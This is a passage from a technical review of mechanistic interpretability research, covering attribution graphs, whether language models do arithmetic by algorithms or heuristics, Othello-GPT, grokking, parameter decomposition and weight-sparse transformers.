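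The researchers also acknowledge that a lookup table is unusually easy with only 16 possible inputs. With 20 XOR pairs instead of two, a network of the same design would need 41 neurons, but a table would need more than a million latents just for the cases where the answer is true. For Gemma, they don't know which graph is correct, and the per-layer transcoders may have added steps the model doesn't take.

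The incentive seems real, but nobody has shown how often it distorts graphs of large models. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case. For an analogy about capitals, the per-layer graph contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another, while the cross-layer graph linked the two almost directly. But when they compared the effects of changes, both kinds of transcoder predicted the directions of those effects about equally well, which would be surprising if the cross-layer version were far less faithful overall.

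The argument does weaken the case for choosing between the two by replacement score. Shorter paths raise the score whether or not the model takes fewer steps, so a score of 0.61 against 0.37 doesn't show that the cross-layer transcoder captures more of the real computation.

### Traces of other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and most of the scores come from an 18-layer model that, as Barez and colleagues note, is relatively small. Extending the method to larger models takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million latents, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B model, with 5 million. The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder also grows with the square of the number of layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders,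 gives a formula for this number. For an 80-layer model, it comes to about 20 times as many parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents.

Other work extends the approach to new tasks and kinds of model, using similar approximations. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces how models use stored information, with fixed attention patterns and an error term for every MLP. It keeps at most 4,096 latents per graph before pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses 32 transcoders to trace circuits in FLUX.1, an image generator. The image and text parts of the model needed different sparsity penalties, because a single penalty either left too many image latents active or led to poor reconstruction of the text activations.

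The best support for an individual circuit may be finding it again in another model. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers found very similar two-step circuits for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. An intermediate "Texas" step that appears in separately trained models is unlikely to be an artifact of one transcoder. Most attribution graphs have no counterpart from a second model for comparison.

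## Whether a skill is one algorithm or many heuristics

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. If a model adds every pair of numbers by the same procedure, the graph for 36 + 59 also explains much of how it adds 71 + 18. If it uses a different mix of shortcuts for each sum, the two graphs may have little in common, and explaining the skill means explaining all the shortcuts. Researchers have studied this question most closely in arithmetic, where they know every right answer and can test every input in a range.

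Here, an algorithm is a fixed series of steps, like column addition, that gives the right answer for every input of some kind. A heuristic gives only partial information about the answer or works only on some inputs. For example, one heuristic for subtraction gives only a range for the result, such as 150 to 180.

### How to tell them apart

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model uses one algorithm or many heuristics, because enough heuristics together can be right nearly every time, and a model can carry out a sound algorithm with noisy numbers and get some answers wrong. Researchers therefore look for the components that affect the answer, usually by swapping in activations from another prompt. They plot when each component is active across many inputs and work out which outputs it promotes. Then they remove groups of components and see which inputs the model gets wrong. Removing a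 step that every calculation uses should impair performance on all inputs, whereas removing a heuristic should mostly impair it on the inputs that heuristic applies to, and perhaps only on some of those, because other heuristics still promote the right answer.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) followed these steps in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, using Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without any extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. They kept only problems with a single-token answer, so the model had to do the whole calculation in one forward pass. The details below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named, and the other three gave similar results.

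To find the circuit, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. They repeated this on 100 correctly answered problems per operation. Just six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication took 20. Three heads were used in all four operations, and each copied one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. The first MLP added facts about each number to that number's vector. For example, one of its neurons was active for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers ending in 8. A linear classifier could read the answer reliably only at the final position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the MLPs in the second half of the network seem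 to produce it.

With everything outside this circuit held at its average activation, the model scored 0.96, where the intact model scores 1. The score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit rather than measuring accuracy, so a right answer with a logit of 19 scores quite well even if a wrong answer has a logit of 20.

Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, and about 45% of the important neurons for one operation were unique to it. Many had patterns of activity that a person could recognise:

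| Heuristic | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Both numbers leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The digits fit a template | The result has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
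| Several results | The result is one of a few values (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of matching answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to supply information for later neurons.

The researchers labeled each neuron by comparing the prompts that activated it most with the prompts that each heuristic should cover. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one heuristic. The labels are approximate. For example, one addition neuron most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, but its labels are "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "5 as the tens digit", none of which matches that range exactly. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by eye and may have imposed human categories on the model.

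They then set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. This lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. In a second test, they removed the neurons that best matched each heuristic that applied to a particular problem, all at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

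On average, the model's wrong answers had more applicable neurons than its right ones, but those neurons gave the correct result slightly less total support. The errors therefore don't seem to come from having too few heuristics.

The training history comes from Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints. The final set of heuristics built up gradually between step 23,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain at the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or that an algorithm was replacing them. But Pythia gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. A model that becomes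 good at arithmetic might develop differently.

### How weak heuristics single out one answer

In a simplified version of the earlier example, 226 − 68 = 158, four heuristics each add one point to the score of every number from 0 to 999 that fits them. One heuristic fits numbers within a certain range, which is taken from a real neuron in Llama3-8B. The other three are of types that Nikankin and colleagues found. The equal weights are invented for simplicity.

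| Heuristic | Numbers that fit | 158 | 168 | 153 | 156 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The most specific heuristic allows 31 answers, but only 158 fits all four heuristics. Removing the tens-digit heuristic leaves 158 tied with 168 and 178, while removing the evenness heuristic leaves it tied only with 153. In a real model, which has many more heuristics of unequal strength, removing one changes the answer only sometimes, which fits the partial drop in accuracy that the researchers measured.

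A neuron that is active when the result's tens digit is 5 must already combine the two numbers in some way. Calling it a heuristic describes when it is active and what it promotes, but not what makes it active on the right prompts.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The activations for a number *a* turned out to be close to a fixed matrix times a list of nine quantities:

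a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, completing one turn every T steps. Together with the linear term *a*, these circles form a generalised helix.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With T = 10, each unit is 36°, so for 36 + 59, the 6 gives 216° and the 9 gives 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. With T = 100, each unit is only 3.6°. The sum lands on 342°, the position of 95, but a small error in the angle would make it 94 or 96. Combining the two circles gives the approximate size of the sum and a more reliable last digit.

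The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on much smaller networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into logits. To test the representation, the researchers gave the model a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced its activations with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the actual activations. The nine quantities therefore carry most of what the model needs for addition.

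Their account has a gap at the most important step. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs turn two helices into the helix for the sum. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they couldn't isolate this calculation. They also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

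It also works less well in some newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found 22 directions in Gemma4-12B-it that they could use to change the model's answer to a sum. The 11 directions most closely aligned with such circles recovered only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. Which circles a model learns may also depend on the base in which numbers are written. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a network trained on six-digit addition in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15.

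### Separate circuits for digits, and two routes in Claude

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) instead looked for neurons whose activity depended on the calculation in the units, tens or hundreds column. They then copied those neurons' activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units neurons' activations from the second sum into the first changed only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer exactly as intended for 51% of sums in the units column, 33% in the tens and 68.5% in the hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

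In Llama 3 8B, the addition circuits for the three positions together covered an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. The two studies used different criteria, and a neuron whose activity varies with the units column counts towards the 60% even if the model could add correctly without it. The main tests left out sums with carries, where the columns depend on one another, although Baeumel and colleagues report that these sums use the same mechanisms.

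Lindsey and colleagues found another division of work between two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given 36 + 59, the model estimates the sum on one route and works out its last digit on the other. The last-digit route includes latents that work like an entry in an addition table. They are active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and they feed latents for sums ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate that narrows the sum to ten consecutive candidates is enough to get 95.

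Each route alone is a heuristic, but the routes feed into shared later steps, so together they are more like a graph of heuristics than a bag of them. The table latents are also active outside explicit arithmetic, such as when the model predicts the year of a journal volume. To look beyond single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues studied the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input. These weights are often harder to read than attribution graphs because unrelated latents interfere with one another, but they helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

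### Rival theories or different levels

Much of the apparent conflict is about the level of description. Consider a neuron that is active when the sum leaves 3 after division by 5. Its input could be proportional to

cos(2π(a + b − 3)/5)

which is largest for exactly those sums. Nikankin and colleagues would label the neuron a remainder heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads from the circle with T = 5. Similarly, a neuron that promotes results with 6 as the tens digit is a digit-pattern heuristic and could also belong to the circuit for the tens column. Claude's two routes resemble the slow and fast circles, although nobody has shown that they are the same thing.

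The neurons in GPT-J support this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons vary periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, mostly with the same four periods. When they replaced these inputs with values from fitted formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Researchers still disagree about whether the model computes a representation of the sum before the heuristics act, or whether the sum emerges only from the heuristics' combined effects. The removal tests are weaker evidence on this question than they may seem. In the problem-by-problem test, Nikankin and colleagues chose many of the neurons because they matched the correct result. Removing neurons that promote 158 should make 158 less likely however the model arrived at it, even if it used an algorithm whose last step involves many neurons.

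The levels also differ greatly in size. The helix takes nine quantities to describe, while the neuron formulas take about 124,000 fitted numbers (27 for each of 4,587 neurons). Even with that many numbers, the formulas lose a quarter of the performance and don't explain how the helices combine. "The model adds by rotation" is a good summary of the representation, but an account of the mechanism still has to cover thousands of parts.

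Reuse is a better reason to call a mechanism an algorithm, because a mechanism that serves several tasks needs explaining only once. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to do ordinary addition and to count forward through weekdays, months and hours. To find the month six months after August, for instance, it would add 8 and 6 in base 10 and then convert 14 to February. The study found that the model doesn't rotate its separate circular representation of the months, although it could have found the answer that way.

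### Symbols, words and code

In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the bag of heuristics also stays the same when the form of the question changes, in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short stories. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of multiplications depended on the form, at 75% for symbols, 97% for code and 65% for stories.

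Even so, the three forms shared neurons, and the overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and fell as the researchers included less important ones. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs, roughly 100 to 500 per layer, preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication.

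They conclude that failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The copying test is weaker evidence for this than the 97% figure makes it seem. The copied activations came from late layers, at the last token of a run that was about to produce the right answer, so they may have carried the answer itself. The test would then show that both forms use the same neurons to output a result, but not that they compute it the same way.

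The labels varied more across the three forms than the set of neurons did. Averaged over the four operations, only 31% of the shared neurons got exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms. Partial agreement was much higher, and a neuron can have several labels, so the neurons may still do related things in each form. But a label derived from symbolic sums may not accurately describe what the same neuron does in a word problem.

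### Comparing lengths and multiplying

"Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" has a simple exact solution, which is to convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models from the Qwen and Olmo families do well when the two quantities are far apart and much worse when they are close. The size of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, is

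(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first bracket compares the numbers, and the second compares the units in metres. The total is negative, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

When Qwen3-4B-Base compared two similar metric lengths, the true gap between them explained 2% of the variance in how strongly it preferred one answer. Two crude cues, which side had the larger number and which side had the larger unit, explained 76%. An exact calculation with a little random noise wouldn't produce that pattern.

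Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's representations of the number difference and the unit difference, and its answers changed accordingly. This worked better than changing its representations of the two converted quantities. The result is evidence that the model handles numbers and units separately, but it is little evidence about whether the calculation is exact, because the two differences add up to the exact gap. The researchers say they cannot rule out other explanations.

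The evidence on multiplication comes from the digits that models get wrong. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of numbers with three to five digits. The models soon got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. In 48 × 39 = 1872, for example, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9, and 40 × 30 is enough to suggest a leading 1. The middle digits, 8 and 7, depend on all four input digits and on carries. The researchers measured how often a few input digits suffice to determine each output digit, and the result followed the same U-shape as the models' accuracy.

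This result shows that models learn the easy parts of multiplication first. Deng and colleagues take it as proof that models learn shortcuts and not multiplication, but the middle digits are harder for any method, and a half-learned version of long multiplication might produce a similar curve. The study measures only outputs, so it can't establish which mechanism produced them.

It also found that Llama and Gemma models trained to give the product directly were right 73% of the time, while those trained to write out an eight-step method based on doubling were right 98% of the time. In the second case, the algorithm is in the text, and each forward pass only has to do one easy step. A model can therefore follow an algorithm across many tokens while using a set of heuristics to produce each one.

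### Board games and brackets

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learns to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. The version in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that its top prediction is illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on the missing games was 0.02%, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

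*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others, describes many separate rules tied to particular squares, rather than the compact form of the game's rules that might be expected from a model this reliable. One of them is roughly "if a disc has just landed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved". The real rule depends on the colours of those discs and applies in the same way all over the board, but the model's version ignores the colours and covers only one stretch of one line, so the model needs many others like it.

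Heuristics can therefore generalise very well to new inputs, at least on a board with only 64 squares. Nikankin and colleagues think arithmetic is different because no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result. That is true of arithmetic in general, but when numbers are limited to 300, a large enough collection of heuristics could cover every case too.

The distinction is unclear in bracket matching. A string of brackets is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets, and if no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it. The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second. Each test alone is a heuristic, but together they are an exact algorithm. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a small transformer trained on this task and found components that roughly carried out each test. Their description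 recovered much of the model's performance, but not all of it. The two tests count as an algorithm because they are enough to cover every string, whereas Othello-GPT needs a great many simple rules.

### From memorising to one algorithm

The clearest counterexample to the heuristics account is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues taught a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, training it on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible problems. The network soon got all of its training problems right but failed on the rest, which means it had memorised the answers. After thousands more passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

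By then the network had learned the Clock algorithm. It represented each number on a few circles, and gave each possible answer *c* a score close to a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with a different whole number *k* for each circle. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For other answers the terms mostly disagree, so their sum is smaller. A handful of circles is enough for all 12,769 problems. The circles had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on new problems rose sharply only as the memorised part faded.

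The conditions were unusual. The network had to learn only one operation with an exact mathematical structure, and it kept training on the same few thousand problems long after it had got them all right. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the shift didn't happen without this or some similar pressure. When the network was trained on a much larger share of the problems, it generalised almost from the start. Varma and colleagues later proposed that memorising takes larger weights for every additional example, while the algorithm doesn't. Weight decay therefore favours the algorithm once there are enough examples.

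Language models learn arithmetic under very different conditions. Sums are a small part of their training text, most of that text appears only once or a few times, and any shortcut that makes the right token somewhat more likely reduces the training loss. This may be why Nikankin and colleagues saw heuristics accumulate in Pythia with no sudden shift. The helices in larger models suggest that their training also creates some pressure towards compact solutions, but nobody has shown a general language model replacing its heuristics with a single algorithm.

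Even the one-layer networks don't all add the same way. As Kantamneni and Tegmark recount, Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some use a different procedure, which they called the Pizza algorithm. One step turns cos(k(a + b)/2) into cos(k(a + b)), and for a while nobody knew how the MLP did this. In 2024 Yip and colleagues worked out that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin slice of the area under a curve. Someone who studied those neurons one at a time would have found many slightly different parts, with no sign that a single formula accounted for them all.

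## Other ways to decompose a network, and networks trained to be simpler

Some of what sparse dictionaries leave unexplained may resemble the neurons of the Pizza networks, which are complicated piece by piece but simple in the right units. Researchers have therefore tried decomposing networks into other units, and have also trained networks whose parts should be easier to separate.

One option is to go back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. This approach uses the model's original MLPs, so there is no reconstruction error. But the neurons may still be polysemantic, which would make them hard to interpret.

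### Splitting the weights

Partly because larger dictionaries keep splitting their latents, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. This approach, parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, so that for an incoming vector x

Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the input x with its direction v, then outputs its direction u scaled by that number. Suppose v₁ responds to French and v₂ to dogs. On a French text with no dogs, v₂·x is zero, so deleting the second subcomponent doesn't change the output.

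There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour, input by input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used smaller pieces and handled slightly larger models. These were still mostly toy models with known mechanisms. The methods could recover those mechanisms even when they didn't line up with particular neurons, heads or layers.

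*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network predicts which subcomponents are necessary on each token. Training removes the others, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the output. Some removals are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging combination.

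The search is meant to catch false explanations. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes the output. Without this stricter test, a decomposition could even have a separate component for every training text, which would reproduce every output without showing anything about how the network works.

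About 10,000 subcomponents were live, and an average of 205 were necessary on each token. Some performed computations that the model distributes across attention heads. For example, one pair interacted to produce attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer.

The number of live subcomponents also barely depended on the maximum the researchers allowed. When they varied that maximum eightfold, the number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while transcoders used nearly all their latents. This is some evidence that the number of mechanisms found need not grow with the size of the decomposition. However, the count excludes anything active less than once in a million tokens, and much of a long tail would be that rare.

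### Where the leftover goes

With a small correction term, the subcomponents add up exactly to the original weights, so no error node is needed. But the necessary ones do not reproduce the model's predictions by themselves:

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the correction | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones and random portions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
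| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model first reached the same loss. By a similar measure, the largest GPT-4 dictionary recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer. 12% for a whole model is therefore a good result, although the two models are too different to compare closely. Still, the thousands of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents clearly help the model predict text, and the unexplained computation is now in them.

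The search for damaging removals shows the same thing. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a useful decomposition shouldn't have to survive an unlimited search, because the search can exploit random noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The apparent size of a mechanism also depends on the test. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. One graph for this prediction had only 14 subcomponents. It worked when the researchers removed everything else completely, but failed when the search could restore parts of the rest. When they used the search to prune a graph for predicting the bracket just after "u", 162 subcomponents remained. Even this larger graph shows only which subcomponents influence which others, not how the MLPs' nonlinear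 steps combine them.

### Larger models

In a May 2026 LessWrong post, the team described parameter decomposition as more or less ready to use at scale. A commenter on the post acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

Results from September are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They then gave a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For components found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing.

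Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It learns a sparse dictionary of activations at the same time as the weight components, and each latent turns one component on or off. On Qwen3 8B, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, whereas the older method did no better than random.

Cao and colleagues scaled the method partly by dropping two requirements that made parameter decomposition different: that the components add up to the original weights, and that the inactive ones be removable in any combination. Their components only approximate the matrix's output, so there is a reconstruction error again. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework.

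The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and mostly tests whether components are easy to describe, so it doesn't prove that the stricter approach can't scale. But the evidence for that approach on a complete language model still comes from one with 67 million parameters. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rewrites each trained matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Its code covers the 48 matrices in the body of GPT-2 small, but only single matrices in Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters.

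### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, and only the strength varies. It may therefore take many latents to imitate one operation that has different results for different inputs. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the latents with small matrices, each of which has its own switch:

MLP output ≈ sum of φ(e·x − b) × UVx

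Here e and b determine when a transform is active, φ is a nonlinear function that sets its strength, and the matrix UV determines what it does to x. Because UV acts on the whole vector x, one transform can produce different outputs for different inputs.

Addition shows why this could help. A full table of latents like Haiku's would have 100 entries, one for each pair of final digits. But if the model represents final digits on a circle, adding 9 is the same rotation whatever the other digit is. In principle, ten transforms, one for each digit to be added, could replace the table.

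On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mixtures had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and total number of parameters. The smallest mixtures beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer model used for circuit tracing, the mixtures also predicted more accurately how the MLP's output would respond to small changes in its input. Transcoders seemed to become less accurate at this as they grew, while the mixtures' accuracy was more stable.

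Comparing at equal L0 favors the mixtures, though. An active latent writes along one direction, whereas an active transform in the Haiku experiments could write along 32 to 512 directions, so ten active transforms may need far more explanation than ten active latents.

Lindsey and colleagues could usually describe when a transform was active, such as on Spanish text, but found it harder to describe what it did. Some transforms seemed redundant, like a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The method also needs sparse autoencoders to supply the features that the transforms act on, and those autoencoders have their own errors. So the mixtures remove some reconstruction error in single layers of production-scale models, but part of the computation is then in matrices that are hard to interpret.

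The researchers suggest rewriting an autoencoder's error as a sum of contributions from pairs of earlier features and transforms, which might eventually help with rare concepts as well. A concept too rare to have its own latent might then appear as a common feature changed by a common transform. The researchers had not yet tried this.

### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can train a network with far fewer connections instead of decomposing a finished one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from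 and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. When a sparse model and a dense model had equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

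The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake.

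Small circuits can still mislead. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori largely replicated the reduction in circuit size on simple English tasks, then searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes.

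In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes these failures to the circuit search rather than to sparse training. He had also removed nodes by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful.

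### How much of a sparse network has an explanation

A circuit covers only one task, and its parts may also be used in other tasks. The six channels in the list-nesting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified circuit uses only four. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of its models' computation remain uninterpreted.

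Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to measuring coverage. They sampled nonzero MLP weights, set each one to zero, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least three-quarters of the harm, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most a quarter. The rule also had to meet both thresholds reliably on new text.

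| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense model matched to Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a reliable rule for when they matter, but most nonzero weights did not, even in very small models. Such a rule also doesn't explain what a weight contributes.

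### Cost, and links to ordinary models

Making a network of a given size sparser reduces its capability. Gao and colleagues improved both capability and interpretability by increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. However, their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers say training frontier models this way will be infeasible. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

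Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and MLP. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models and pushed the mixtures' predictions to match the dense model's. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change to a signal for lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

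A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Anything it translates badly adds reconstruction error, so the explanation of the dense model is still incomplete. One way to limit the compute needed would be to build a bridged model only for a narrow set of inputs, such as cases of refusal or deception, but Gao and colleagues had not tested this.

The sparse equivalent of a dense network may also be very large. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic, rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. Some of these are just side effects of fitting so many connections into a small network. For example, a strong connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text.

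Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. That still leaves about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. The researchers suspect that better units would reduce the number of connections, but even among the most effective ones, they found more helpful connections than the transformer has parameters.

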